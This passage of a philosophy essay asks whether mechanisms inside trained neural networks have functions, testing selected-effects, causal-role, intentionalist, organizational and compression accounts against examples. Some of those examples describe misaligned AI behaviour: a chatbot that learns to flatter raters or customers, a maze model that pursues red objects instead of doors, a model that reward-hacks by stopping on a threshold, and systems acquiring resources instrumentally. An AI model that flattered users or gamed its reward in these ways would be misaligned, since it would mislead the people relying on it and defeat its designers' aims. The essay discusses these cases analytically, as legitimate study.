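Cummins addresses the thumping himself. He says an analysis is more worthwhile the simpler the parts' capacities are than the system's, the more the two differ in kind, and the more complicated the organization that connects them. Explaining a noisy system by its noisy parts does badly on all three criteria, though he admits that the difference between a good analysis and a pointless one is a matter of degree. Other philosophers, including Paul Sheldon Davies and Carl Craver, make the restriction firmer by requiring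 hierarchical systems, in which parts explain what the whole does and smaller parts explain what those parts do. The adding network passes Cummins's test easily, since no single part of it can add modulo 113 and doing so takes an intricate arrangement of simple operations.

Unfortunately, this view also assigns functions within tumors. Tumors stimulate the growth of blood vessels, which bring them oxygen, and this helps explain how tumors grow. The explanation is complicated, it involves several levels of organization, and cancer researchers have good reason to want it. Relative to that explanation, the vessels have the function of feeding the tumor. Anyone who thinks that functions should benefit the organism will reject this. Some philosophers therefore count only contributions to an organism's goals, or to its survival and reproduction. It is hard to see how to apply that restriction to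 a language model, which doesn't reproduce and may not have goals. People looking for harmful mechanisms in a network also benefit from being able to analyze them the way cancer researchers analyze tumors.

### Can a part fail at its causal role?

Malfunction is a more serious problem, since a heart that cannot pump fails Cummins's first condition. Amundson and Lauder reply that anatomists can still identify it as a heart by its tissue, connections and development. That seems right, but identifying the heart doesn't explain what is wrong with it.

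One remedy is a statistical norm. Christopher Boorse, for instance, takes a part's normal contribution to be the one that such parts typically make, so a heart that doesn't pump is defective because most hearts do. Millikan's objection to averages applies here too, since a disease would count as normal if it were widespread enough. A statistical norm for networks also needs a population to average over. Copies of one model can't serve as that population, because they have the same weights and so share any fault. Networks trained separately may differ without any of them being faulty, as the clock and pizza networks do.

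Comparing what a mechanism does on new inputs with what it typically did in training might be a better way to identify malfunctions, but it doesn't always settle whether the mechanism is malfunctioning, because its typical behavior can fit more than one description. In the maze example, the red-responding mechanism typically led the model to doors, so it would be malfunctioning when it ignored a blue one. But it also typically led the model to red things, and it still does, so under that description it would be working properly.

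Other defenders of the causal-role account observe that whether a heart can pump depends on the conditions. A failing heart may pump well enough with medication but not without it. So it can have the function of pumping, because it has the capacity under some conditions, and still be malfunctioning, because it can't pump well enough under normal ones. This helps with parts that could still work, though it leaves open which conditions are normal.

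Garson accepts a minimal sense of "function" in which nothing malfunctions. If an accident crushes your kneecap so that you can no longer extend your knee, the kneecap has not malfunctioned in this sense, but merely supports different activities than before. Neander (2017) argues in *Functional analysis and the species design* that physiologists need both a minimal notion and a notion of normal function to explain how bodies work, and that Cummins's original definition captures neither.

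### How much of the human genome has a function?

The two accounts can give very different answers about the same data, as a dispute about DNA shows. In 2012 ENCODE, an international project to catalogue the working parts of the human genome, announced that about 80 percent of the genome was functional. It counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it took part in reproducible biochemical activity, for example if the cell copied it into RNA or a protein attached to it. Many evolutionary biologists objected. Comparisons with other species suggest that selection has preserved only around a tenth of the genome, while mutations build up in the rest without apparent harm. On the selected-effects account, most of ENCODE's 80 percent would have no function, despite its biochemical activity. Garson cites a 2013 paper by the biologist W. Ford Doolittle as showing how estimates of this kind conflate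 two senses of "function".

ENCODE's standard was looser than Cummins's. A protein may attach to a piece of DNA without this helping to explain anything the cell can do, just as a network may carry information it never uses. A strict causal-role count would therefore be lower than 80 percent. It would still differ from a selected-effects count, because it would include newly inserted DNA that happens to help control a gene, even if selection had not yet favored it, and leave out a gene that selection had favored but a mutation had just disabled.

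Many philosophers conclude that biology needs both notions. Millikan (2002), in *Biofunctions*, calls argument over the one correct analysis of function "quite pointless" and treats Cummins's notion as useful in biology alongside her own. Amundson and Lauder explain why neither notion could replace the other. The muscles and bones of a jaw may all share one selected effect, chewing food, while each contributes to the chewing in its own way. An anatomist needs to know these contributions, not just the shared effect, to understand how the jaw works, but they may not explain why the animal has a jaw.

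Asking what a mechanism in a network is for may mean asking what it contributes or asking why training kept it. In the first sense, unintended functions are common and fairly easy to demonstrate. For example, nobody told the adding network to use trigonometry, but interventions showed that it did. A mechanism that helps a model flatter people also has that function, relative to an explanation of the flattery, whether or not training kept it for that reason.

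But a function of this kind sets no standard that the mechanism could fail to meet. If further training left Haiku's line-break features with no influence on the rhyme, they would have lost their function rather than failed to perform it. Similarly, the maze model's red-responding mechanism had the function of helping the model find doors only while the doors were red. When the engineers painted them blue, the mechanism lost that function but kept the function of leading the model to red things.

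## The view that an artifact's functions come from its makers and users

If the maze model walks past a blue door to reach a red box, its engineers will say it has gone wrong, because they built it to find doors. They don't need a history of its training or an analysis of its parts to say so.

On intentionalist theories, an artifact has a function because someone designs, makes or uses it for that purpose. Neander takes this view of artifacts, though she thinks biological functions require a history of selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on artifacts, she holds that designers give a thing its function as soon as they choose it for an effect they believe or hope it will have. For example, someone who pounds in a nail with the heel of a shoe immediately gives the heel that function.

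Intentions can explain functions that the selected-effects and causal-role accounts have trouble with. Artiga points out in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* that the first zipper already had the function of joining two pieces of clothing, even though there were no earlier zippers to select from. An amulet against the evil eye is for protecting people from it, although no amulet has ever done so or could. A prototype that doesn't work yet is still for whatever its inventor hopes it will do.

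### Why a trained model might be like a hammer

In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, an online conversation among the AI alignment researchers Ramana, Steve and John, Steve distinguishes original from derived purpose. He says a hammer is for pounding nails only because people want nails pounded, whereas a living thing has functions "for itself", meaning that it benefits when its parts perform them. A hammer's owner might start using it only as a doorstop. Steve thinks most philosophers would say that whether the hammer has then gained or lost a function depends on our intentions, and that there is no deeper fact to find, but wouldn't say the same about hearts. Ramana disagrees about the hammer and thinks its function is a fact about how its matter is arranged.

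A trained model seems to be an artifact, like a hammer. It doesn't eat, heal or reproduce, and it is hard to see what it gains by performing well. People choose its data, its loss and its uses, and they discard it when it doesn't suit them. If all its functions come from people, then an "unintended function" is a contradiction. On this view, a model that engineers trained to find doors but that heads for red boxes is a defective door-finder, and its tendency to head for red things is just a side effect of how it turned out.

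This conclusion fits how people treat products. Suppose training strengthened a mechanism because it flattered the raters. On the selected-effects account, that mechanism works properly when it flatters. But customers who bought the model for honest advice would call it faulty, as the intentionalist does, and the company that sold it would probably agree.

### Whose intentions count?

The philosopher Beth Preston rejects the idea that artifacts get their functions from a maker's intention. She calls it "a mare's nest of loose ends and little-recognized problems", according to a review of her book *A Philosophy of Material Culture* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. One problem is whether the intention should be the designer's, the producer's or the user's. For a language model, the candidates include the researchers who design the training, the raters whose judgments supply the reward,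 the company that sells the model, and the user, who may want help writing a poem or committing fraud.

Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, answer by tying functions to what they call use plans. A use plan is a series of actions, involving some objects, that is meant to reach a goal. One plan for making coffee involves putting water in the pot and filling a filter with grounds. On their theory, a person justifiably ascribes to an object the function of doing something, relative to a plan, when three conditions hold:

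1. The person believes that the object can do it, and that the plan works partly because of this.
2. The person can justify these beliefs.
3. The person has communicated the plan and these beliefs to others, or has received the plan along with testimony that its designer holds them.

The same aspirin tablet can therefore be a painkiller under one plan and a blood thinner under another. A car's function is to transport people, not to make noise, because its designers gave it a role in a plan for getting somewhere. Some plans are also socially recognized as the proper use of a thing, so a screwdriver isn't a paint-can opener even though people open paint cans with it. In their book *Technical Functions* (2010), Houkes and Vermaas count inventive users as designers, including parents who use a telephone to listen in on their sleeping children.

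This view works well for a whole model. If a company tests a model, finds that it writes good code and sells it as a coding assistant, writing code is its function. The view works less well for mechanisms inside the model. Before Lindsey and colleagues found the features that set up rhymes in Haiku, nobody believed those features could do anything, so nobody could have ascribed a function to them. Now somebody could, although the features do just what they did before. Houkes and Vermaas might reply that they are describing objects people use, and that nobody was using the features. That is fair, but it means their theory can't classify undiscovered mechanisms as working or defective.

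Ordinary artifacts can also have functions that nobody intended. Artiga's example is a totem pole, which strengthens a group's identity even if no one in the group knows it does. Sociologists call such effects latent functions. On Artiga's theory, an effect is a paradigm case of an artifact's function only if people have reproduced artifacts of that type partly because of the effect, and someone in control designs, makes or uses the particular artifact for that effect. An effect that meets only one of these conditions might still be a marginal case of a function.

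Other philosophers give intentions even less weight. Eaton, in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, calls the maker's-intention view fatally flawed and prefers an account like Millikan's. Preston thinks an artifact has a proper function, which comes from its history of reproduction, in addition to any functions it has in Cummins's sense. A plate's proper function is to hold food, but it can also function as a saucer under a potted plant. She accepts that people have intentions, but argues that a culture reproduces those intentions along with the plates.

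So being an artifact is not enough to rule out unintended functions. A flattering model might be somewhat like the totem pole. Suppose customers keep coming back to a company's model because it flatters them, though nobody at the company has noticed this, and the company bases each new model on the previous one because customers come back. The flattery would then help explain why the company keeps reproducing the mechanism behind it. Anyone who accepts that totem poles have latent functions would need a further reason to deny that the model has one.

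### What a product inherits from the process that made it

Millikan's theory of derived functions allows designers' intentions to give artifacts functions, but doesn't make intentions the only source of functions. Her example is a chameleon, whose skin contains a mechanism for matching whatever the animal is sitting on. On an unusual background, the skin may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has ever had. This shade has no history of selection, but it is for camouflage because the mechanism that produced it is for camouflage. Millikan thinks intentions work similarly, since their function is to bring about what the person intends. On her theory, a new invention therefore gets a function from its inventor's intention, even if it doesn't work.

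Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, spells out when a product inherits a function:

1. The producer has the functions of making such a product and of achieving some further effect.
2. It achieves the further effect by first making the product.
3. It made this particular product in roughly the normal way.

In a honeybee, for example, one mechanism produces a dance that indicates where the bee found nectar. The dance sends other bees there, and they bring the nectar back. A dance that indicates nectar to the southeast therefore inherits the functions of sending bees southeast and bringing in nectar. Garson considers such derived functions an ad hoc addition to the theory. Roloff replies that Garson should already accept that a mechanism can have the function of producing whatever suits its present circumstances, and that derived functions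 follow from this.

Programmers have reused gradient descent many times because it lowers the loss, so lowering the loss is plausibly its function, whatever any one engineer has in mind. It does this by changing the weights, which sometimes builds a mechanism into the network. On Roloff's conditions, the mechanism then inherits the function of keeping the loss low or, in reinforcement learning, the reward high. In the maze, it also inherits a function from the engineers' intention, which is to find doors. It does not inherit the function of leading the model to red things, because the algorithm isn't for that and the engineers didn't intend it.

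These inherited functions can conflict. If a model stops on the threshold instead of leaving the maze, the mechanism that stops it performs one function, getting reward, but fails at another, getting the model out. Reward hacking generally has this structure. So these functions don't entirely support the claim that a divergent model is simply defective, because the mechanism is doing something it is for, even though its designers would rather it didn't.

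Whether the red-responding mechanism fails also depends on how one describes the algorithm's function. If the function is to lower the loss on the training examples, the mechanism did its part perfectly, and its behavior in other mazes is irrelevant. But if the function is to lower the loss on the whole task, the mechanism fails when the doors are blue. The second description seems closer to why people use the algorithm, since they hardly need a model for mazes in which they already know where the doors are.

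A more serious problem is that inheritance gives the same function to every mechanism that training builds in the normal way. In Nanda and colleagues' adding network, every layer would inherit the function of helping to get sums right. Nothing about gradient descent or the researchers' intentions gives the first layer the specific function of supplying sines and cosines. Inheritance can therefore explain what the parts of a network are jointly for, but not how their individual functions differ.

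### Artificial or learned?

The philosopher Fred Dretske (1993) reached a more drastic conclusion in *Can intelligence be artificial?*. On his theory of action, thought governs behavior only where learning has connected the two. As Butlin reports the argument, genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because genuine intelligence has to be a product of learning, and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, because Dretske had mentioned learning in connectionist systems (neural networks) in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*.

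The argument might hold for a thermostat, whose makers connected its temperature sensor to the heating. It doesn't hold for AlexNet, unless there is some reason not to count what AlexNet does as learning. Its engineers supplied pictures and labels, but they didn't specify which visual patterns should lead it to answer "panda". A label only identifies what is in the picture, so the fact that people supplied the labels doesn't make everything the network learned from them indirectly theirs. Butlin suggests that the learning requirement may be meant to ensure some independence from what the designers knew, and a network has some of that independence if it uses patterns its designers don't know about.

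*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a published reply to Dretske, disputes the other premise. It distinguishes acquiring a state that represents something from having a state that comes to represent something. Builders could therefore give a machine states that will predictably become representations later. If so, those states could have the content the builders planned and still depend on the machine's own interactions with the world. A machine can be made by people and also learn, so showing that a network is an artifact doesn't show that everything in it gets its function from its makers.

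### Effects that follow from how a thing is made

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, agrees that AI systems are artifacts whose ends come from outside. Aristotle thought that natural things contain the source of their own characteristic changes and artifacts do not. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. People give the bed its purpose, and Fourie thinks they give AI systems theirs by designing, training and deploying them. However, Fourie denies that an AI system malfunctions whenever it does something its designers didn't want.

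Part of the reason is what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity. If someone wants a house, bricks and beams become necessary. Similarly, if people train a system to pursue a long-term goal and deploy it where resources are scarce, acquiring resources may become necessary, even if nobody asked for it. Other effects happen by accident, as when a man goes to the market for vegetables and meets someone who repays him a debt. Fourie concludes that people should manage such tendencies, perhaps by having systems plan less far ahead, rather than expect to eliminate them like a software bug.

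The maze model fits neither description very well. It didn't need to seek red things to reach doors, since it could have responded to their shape. Its red-seeking also wasn't quite like the meeting in the market, because training rewarded it repeatedly. And an effect can probably still be a defect even if it follows from how a thing is made. Iron rusts because of what it is, and any engineer can predict it, but a car that has rusted through is still defective. Fourie's argument gives a useful reason to expect unwanted behavior, but not a reason to stop judging that behavior by what people wanted.

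### When designers choose the score but not the mechanism

In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) list three possible sources of an AI system's purpose: the designers' intentions, whatever counts as survival for the system, and the goals of the people and the system taken together. They don't choose among these, but they suggest preferring whichever would let people learn the most from the system's output. The choice could matter a good deal for a flattering chatbot. Its designers may have wanted it to give honest help. But if survival for the chatbot means staying in use, and flattered customers are the ones who stay, its purpose might be to flatter. If its purpose comes from shared goals, it depends on what the chatbot and its users are doing together, which could be making decisions or passing the time.

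Cappelen and Dever also use a story to test the appeal to designers' intentions. A programmer trains a system to predict which of a bank's borrowers will default. Because some mistakes cost more than others, the programmer retrains it to minimize the money the bank loses. It may now make more mistakes about who will default, but one could also say that it has become a good detector of *costly* defaults. Finally, the programmer uses the bank's overall financial health as the feedback. Profits go up, but when the head of the bank asks what the system looks for in an application, the programmer no longer knows.

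One answer is that the system looks for loans that will improve the bank's financial health, since the programmer trained it to find them. Cappelen and Dever think this answer is incomplete. If a human adviser gave the bank that answer, we would suspect him of withholding his method. He must be looking for some other property of the applications, and the bank's health is only his reason for looking for it. The same distinction applies to mechanisms inside the system. The programmer's intention may determine what the whole system is for, but the programmer can't have intended a particular mechanism to detect a property that nobody had thought of.

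An intentionalist could reply that the programmer had a general intention that the system should contain whatever works. If "works" means raising the score in training, the maze model's red-responding mechanism works and no longer counts as defective. If it means serving the designers' real aim, the mechanism is for finding doors and fails when they are blue. An intentionalist should prefer the second reading. The fault is still in the design, because nothing in the model has broken. Every copy of the model would go past the same blue door, just as every can opener of a bad design would slip on the same cans.

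Intentionalists also have to account for the model's skill. A hammer with a loose head is bad at pounding nails and no better at anything else, but the maze model goes to red things as reliably as it ever did. An intentionalist can accept this and still refuse to call going to red things a function. But to predict where the model will go, people need to know what its mechanism does now, not just that it is a defective door-finder.

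## The view that functions depend on what a system is now

Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, the molecules form an exact copy of a living person. Donald Davidson described such a creature in 1987 and called it Swampman. Its heart pumps blood, and it might ask you the way to a coffee shop. But it has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on the selected-effects account its heart isn't for pumping. Many philosophers also hold that what a mental state represents depends on functions, a view called teleosemantics. If those functions come from history, Swampman's question isn't about coffee shops. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, Teleosemantics and Kind Essences*, states the natural objection that what a mind represents surely depends on how it is built now rather than where it came from.

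The same problem can arise for a neural network, because its weights are a list of numbers. Suppose engineers train a network and copy its weights to a second computer, and a random number generator on a third computer happens to produce the same list. The three networks respond identically to every input. If training is a kind of selection, the mechanisms in the first network have functions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives a version of this view, on which the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss during training. On this view, the second network has the same functions as the first, since its weights are there because of what the original ones did. The third network has no functions because its weights arose by chance, so nothing in it can malfunction.

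Such a coincidence will never happen to a large network, because a million 16-bit weights can be set in 2 to the power of 16 million ways, a number about 4.8 million digits long. But it can easily happen to a very small network, such as the one-weight network that turns 2 into 6. That network needs a weight of 3, and a whole number drawn at random from 1 to 10 will be 3 one time in ten.

This matters because defenders of historical accounts often dismiss Swampman as fiction. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, Papineau treats teleosemantics as a scientific reduction, which has to fit the real world and not everything we can imagine. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that this strategy fails. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, instead accepts that Swampman's parts have no functions. Tiny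 networks with lucky weights are real, but the historical verdict that their weights have no functions seems tolerable, since few people would insist that a 3 drawn from a hat is *for* anything. If someone kept drawing numbers until the network worked and then stopped, that would arguably be selection, and the 3 would have a function.

Swampman might not lack functions for long. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that on Shea's theory Swampman's internal states can come to represent things once it learns from feedback and settles into successful habits. But if the random network's weights are fixed, it can't learn this way, so it could give excellent answers for years without acquiring a function.

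Ramana Kumar, one of the three researchers who discussed the purpose of hammers, has a different complaint. He thinks evolution explains how something as unlikely as a heart came to exist, but he wants to know what about a heart makes it *for* pumping. He and his colleagues look for an answer that would apply to a swamp heart too. Such an answer would also be useful in practice, because someone who has only a file of weights can't tell whether they came from training or from chance. On a historical account, that person could never establish from the file alone that a mechanism has a function.

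### Parts that maintain the whole

The organizational account looks for a loop that exists now. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, begin with a candle flame. The flame keeps the temperature high enough for combustion, vaporizes wax and draws in oxygen, so it helps to maintain the reactions that produce it. They call this circular dependence closure. They don't assign functions to the parts of a flame, though, because all its chemicals contribute to a single pattern. An organism makes distinct parts that help to maintain it in different ways. On their definition, a part has a function if and only if three conditions hold:

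1. The part contributes to maintaining the organization of a system.
2. That organization helps to produce and maintain the part.
3. The system is differentiated, which means that it produces distinct structures that each help to maintain it in their own way.

A heart meets all three conditions. Oxygen is useful but has no function, because the body doesn't make it and it therefore fails the second condition. A heart that has stopped pumping fails only the first, and it counts as dysfunctional because it belongs to a kind of organism that depends on pumping. Swampman's heart meets the conditions as soon as his body starts to maintain it, although one could quibble that lightning, rather than his body, produced it.

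The definition includes some functions that common sense rejects. Mossio and colleagues allow that holding up glasses may be a secondary function of the nose, and that making a sound may be one of the heart's, if doctors' use of the sound helps keep people alive. The definition also seems to exclude some real functions. Capraru gives the example of *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that changes the behavior of infected mice in a way that spreads the parasite. The change is plainly for spreading the parasite, but it doesn't help maintain the mouse, or the mouse and parasite together. Reproductive organs raise a similar difficulty, since they don't maintain the animal that has them. Mossio and colleagues suggest that these organs help maintain a larger system of successive generations, but concede that nobody has yet worked out the theory of such systems.

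If the system in question is a neural network, its parts fail this account's second condition, whether its weights came from training or from chance. The weights don't replace themselves as the cells of a body do. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that language models depend on people and outside tools for their existence and upkeep, and so have no norms of their own.

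However, the system could be larger than the network. When customers keep paying for a chatbot because it flatters them, the mechanism behind the flattery helps to maintain the company, which in turn maintains the mechanism. The company also has many other parts that do different jobs. Mossio and colleagues leave artifacts for later work, but if medical diagnosis can be part of what maintains a heart, subscriptions can presumably be part of what maintains a chatbot. Flattery would then be a function of the mechanism, although the same weights on a hobbyist's laptop might have no functions at all.

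### Contributing to a goal

Boorse holds that a part's function is its typical contribution to a goal of the system containing it. His notion of a goal comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. A target-seeking missile will reach its target from many starting points and corrects its path if pushed off course. On the cybernetic view, that is enough for the target to be its goal. Tugby, in *Teleology*, defends a theory of this kind partly because it applies widely. The metal strip in a thermostat has the function of gauging temperature, whatever the strip's history. Sea turtles dig holes for their eggs with their flippers, and Boorse counts this as a function of the flippers even if selection never favored them for digging.

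The maze model behaves a lot like the missile. If someone moves it off its path, it turns back toward the red object. By the cybernetic standard, red things are its goal, and the function of the mechanism that responds to red is to get the model to them, so the model isn't malfunctioning when it walks past a blue door. The adding network gives one answer and stops. It doesn't correct its course toward anything, so it has no goal of this kind, and its first layer has no function even though it supplies the sines and cosines for every sum.

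Mossio and colleagues object that the cybernetic standard is too loose because it doesn't separate goal-directed systems from physical systems that merely settle into equilibrium. For example, a marble in a bowl returns to the bottom when someone pushes it.

Dong and Piccinini's *Rethinking Biological Functions* avoids this by listing the goals. For organisms, these are survival, development, reproduction and helping others, and a function is a regular contribution to one of them. Their *Rethinking Functions* defines an artifact's functions as its regular contributions to its users' goals. This reverses the conclusion about the maze, because the users want the model to find doors. The mechanism's function is therefore to find doors, which it now fails to do. Both theories define functions by goals, but they disagree about this mechanism's function because one uses the model's goals and the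 other uses its users' goals.

Because this account relies on the word "regular", it faces the objection about widespread disease. Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi argue in *Selection is Inescapable* that, on this account, lungs would lose their function in a severe enough pneumonia epidemic. It is also unclear how regular an effect must be to count as a function. Sperm have the function of fertilizing eggs, even though at most one in 300 million does so. Heart sounds help doctors fairly often, but that isn't their function.

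Dong and Piccinini reply that a trait's function is what it does when it does contribute. Sperm rarely contribute to reproduction, but when they do, it is nearly always by fertilizing an egg. They suggest setting the threshold so that an effect is regular enough if natural selection could act on it. In a comment on their reply, Hundertmark asks whether any part of the type actually has to perform the function. If none has to, a womb might have the function of releasing eggs, since selection could favor a womb that did so, but if some part has to, the epidemic is a problem again.

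### What a part would do if things were slightly different

Nanay's modal account also does without history. In *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, Nanay (2014) argues that historical accounts are circular. On these accounts, my heart is for pumping because earlier hearts pumped. This requires my heart to be the same type of thing as those earlier hearts. The most plausible reason to group them together is that they all have the function of pumping, but that relies on the notion of function the accounts are meant to define.

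Capraru avoids this problem by tracing a heart back through a line of ancestors whose organs developed in the same way, without mentioning what the organs do. Matching parts is even simpler in copied networks, because each weight in the copy corresponds to the weight at the same place in the original, whatever either of them is for. It is harder to match mechanisms between separately trained networks, since different neurons may do the same job, or no particular group of neurons may do it.

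Nanay's solution is to define the function of an individual part without mentioning any others. Roughly, a part is for doing F if doing F would contribute to the organism's fitness. More exactly, there must be a possible situation, fairly close to the actual one, in which the part does F and this contributes to fitness, and it must be closer than any in which the part does F and this doesn't contribute. A heart that skips a beat is still for pumping, because pumping would have helped. Swampman's heart is for pumping too. Wiggling your ears would also help if it killed every approaching predator, but that situation is too remote to count. Nanay thinks that how close a situation must be depends on what we are trying to explain.

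A network has no fitness, but according to Capraru, Nanay's account of artifacts uses the goals of their users instead. The maze model's users would benefit if the mechanism led it to blue doors, so finding them may be the mechanism's function, but only if a situation in which it does so is close enough to the actual one. Changing the color of a door is a small change to the maze, but changing the weights so that they respond to blue, or to the shape of a door, might be a small change or a large one, and there is no obvious scale for comparing changes to the maze with changes to the weights.

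### Hundertmark's dilemma

In *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, Hundertmark (2023) gives a general argument against accounts like Nanay's. He criticizes theories of what mental states represent, but much the same problem arises wherever a part's function depends on what the part would do. What a thing would do depends on its surroundings. A sugar cube wrapped in plastic film is still soluble, although it won't dissolve if you drop it in water, but a knight in armor isn't vulnerable. So anyone defending such an account has to say whether a part's actual surroundings count in determining what it would do.

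If functions depend on a system's present circumstances, they are too easy to lose. Timothy Schroeder, another critic of historical accounts, holds that a brain state represents something only if the system that produces the state would correct any mismatch between the two. A blindfold prevents this correction, so a blindfolded person's visual states would represent nothing, yet people can have hallucinations and mental images in complete darkness. On Nanay's theory, the states that guide an animal's actions represent things only if representing them correctly would contribute to the animal's fitness. An animal in a sheltered breeding program may be unable to affect its fitness by anything it does. It would then have no representations to guide its actions, and Nanay would have to conclude that it can't act.

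The alternative is to consider what the part would do under standard conditions, such as daylight and a healthy body. Hundertmark asks what makes those conditions standard. He thinks the most plausible answer is that they are the conditions in which everything works as designed. For organisms, design means selection, so this account of function depends on history after all.

The maze model illustrates both halves of the dilemma. In its actual surroundings, where the doors are blue, the mechanism has no tendency to find doors, so on this view it isn't failing at anything. It would find them in mazes with red doors, as in training. But the obvious reasons for treating those mazes as standard are that the model was trained in them, which appeals to history, or that the engineers say so, which appeals to intention.

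Hundertmark considers several replies. The one he finds least promising is to accept that parts gain and lose functions as circumstances change. Another is to look for standard conditions that don't depend on history, but nobody has given a satisfactory account of them. He thinks the best option is to let a part's function depend on what parts of its type do, though this requires an answer to Nanay's worry about types. With Roloff and Bellazzi, he also proposes a compromise called a blueprint function. This is what a part would contribute if the whole system were fully functional and in its natural environment, where past selection determines what counts as fully functional and natural. The individual part doesn't need a selection history of its own. This could work well for the adding network, whose first layer would have the function of supplying sines and cosines as long as training had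 selected the network for adding. But the random copy of that network would still have no functions.

### Purpose as a short description

Ramana and colleagues discuss a proposal that bases purpose on how parts are arranged now, without referring to history or to what a part would do elsewhere. Steve Petersen asks the others to imagine that he has spent decades collecting pieces of driftwood that fit together into a sphere with almost no gaps. John Wentworth says that the pieces are supposed to fit together once they lie in one pile, and that this purpose belongs to the pile and not to each piece. He says the same of pieces that wash ashore together by chance. On his view, the purpose gradually fades as the pieces drift apart.

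Behind these answers is an idea about compression. The shortest computer program that generates a description of some object may have this form:

find the *x* that maximizes *objective*(*x*), subject to *constraints*(*x*)

If a program of this form is much shorter than any other kind, John thinks the object is well modeled as optimized for that objective. Describing the driftwood as pieces that leave as little empty space as possible, and then noting the remaining details, takes far fewer bits than listing the shape of every piece.

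Steve objects that this might give purposes to rocks. The initial conditions of the universe and the laws of physics would compress a rock very well, and physicists can state many of those laws by saying that some quantity is minimized. John replies that we should start from what we already know, including physics, and ask how many more bits adding an objective saves. For a rock, it presumably saves very few.

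John's example of a system that passes this test is a network trained to play Go. Suppose it has a million 16-bit weights, so that listing them takes 16 million bits. Suppose a program containing the rules of Go, the layout of the network and a procedure for finding weights that win takes 800,000 bits, or about 100 kilobytes. If that program reproduced the weights exactly, it would be 95 percent shorter than the list. In practice, training starts from random weights, which leave traces in the final ones, and the program has to list whatever it can't predict. John accepts this and still expects a saving, though a smaller one.

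On this proposal, the three networks with identical weights have the same purpose because the same program describes them. The proposal also lets us identify some malfunctions without appealing to history or standard conditions. If an accident sets a thousand of the Go network's weights to zero, it takes about 20 bits to say where each one is, so the program grows by only about 20,000 bits. The shortest description is then of a network for winning at Go with a thousand exceptions, and it is natural to call the exceptions damage.

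The maze model is a harder case because nothing in it is damaged. A program that generates its weights would have to include the training mazes, where "reach a door" and "reach something red" lead to the same weights. The two versions of the program would differ only in how many bits they need to state the objective. If the program is written from scratch, "red" is probably shorter, since doors are harder to define than colors. For someone who already has both concepts, the two may be about equally short. Compression can therefore detect a departure from the best description of the weights, but it can't determine whether an intact mechanism is failing at one function or succeeding at another.

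Steve has a more basic doubt about whether a heart is *supposed* to pump just because it is well modeled as the result of optimization. Ramana suggests that when something works for things we care about, it is supposed to go on working. That would supply a standard, but one that depends on what people care about.

### Are there deep facts about function?

Abram Demski, in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, distinguishes two meanings of "optimized". A thing is historically optimized if some process optimized it, and structurally optimized if it is built as though some process had. Swampman is only structurally optimized. Demski points out that if structure is enough for meaning, it is hard to exclude stranger cases. Somewhere in the universe, gas particles have probably drifted for an instant into the shape of "1+1=2". Assuming that gas is trying to communicate is a bad way to predict gas in general,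 but it works perfectly for that patch at that moment. Someone who counts structure alone therefore has to accept that the pattern means something, while someone who requires history has to deny that Swampman thinks about the swamp. Demski regards this as more of a choice than a dilemma.

A reader of Demski's post replies that some of Swampman's mechanisms produce internal states that others use, whereas nothing produces the pattern in the gas for anything else to read. The random network is like Swampman in this way, since its later layers use what its earlier layers compute. This makes the structural view more plausible for networks than for gas.

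In the dialogue with Ramana and colleagues, Steve reads the philosopher Daniel Dennett as holding that there are no deep facts about purpose to discover, even for hearts. The ancestors of birds may have used their early wings for balance before they used them to glide, and on this view no fact settles exactly when the wings became *for* gliding. But at some point, treating the wings as gliding equipment would have led to better predictions of the animals' behavior. Ramana and Steve both notice that compression fits this view, because several objectives may describe the same thing about equally briefly.

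Dennett gives the example of a vending machine that was built to accept American quarters and then moved to Panama, where a local coin of the same size and weight also works in it. Accepting that coin would have been a mistake in the United States, but it is what the machine's owners in Panama want, and an American quarter is now the wrong coin. Nothing inside the machine has changed, and Dennett thinks no further fact about the machine determines when its function changed. On his view, no further fact about the maze model would settle whether it is a defective door-finder or a working red-finder.

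## Does gradient descent count as selection?

On Dennett's view, once we know what the maze model does and what people want from it, there is nothing more to find out about what its red-responding mechanism is for. Defenders of the selected-effects account think we also need to know why training kept the mechanism. But that reason gives the mechanism a function only if training is a kind of selection, which isn't obvious. When someone files a blank key until it turns the lock, the key's final shape also depends on its effects, but hardly anyone would call the filing selection.

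### Three differences from natural selection

There are many zebras, but an ordinary training run has only one set of weights at any moment, with no rival network doing better or worse. This is a problem for every version of the account that defines functions by comparative success, including Garson's generalized version, which counts differential retention only when it happens in a population.

Networks don't have offspring. The training program replaces a network's weights with slightly different ones, which looks more like an animal learning than breeding. Millikan, Neander and Godfrey-Smith tie functions to things that reproduce, or to what those things produce, so the lack of offspring threatens their accounts of function but not Garson's.

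The remaining difference is that mutations occur whether or not they would help, while the training program calculates which small change would most reduce the loss and makes it. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models both kinds of process. In its Darwinian model, inherited behavior is fixed, and a population adapts only as its better-adapted members become more common. This can take arbitrarily long if those members are rare at the start. In its Lamarckian model, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned, and the initial rarity stops mattering. Gradient descent is closer to the Lamarckian model, since each step builds on the improvements from earlier steps.

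The standard definitions of selected effects don't require variation to be blind, but they assume that a trait exists because it did better than actual alternatives. If every change is already an improvement when it arrives, selection among alternatives seems unnecessary. Shea's definition handles this problem best because it requires only stabilization by feedback.

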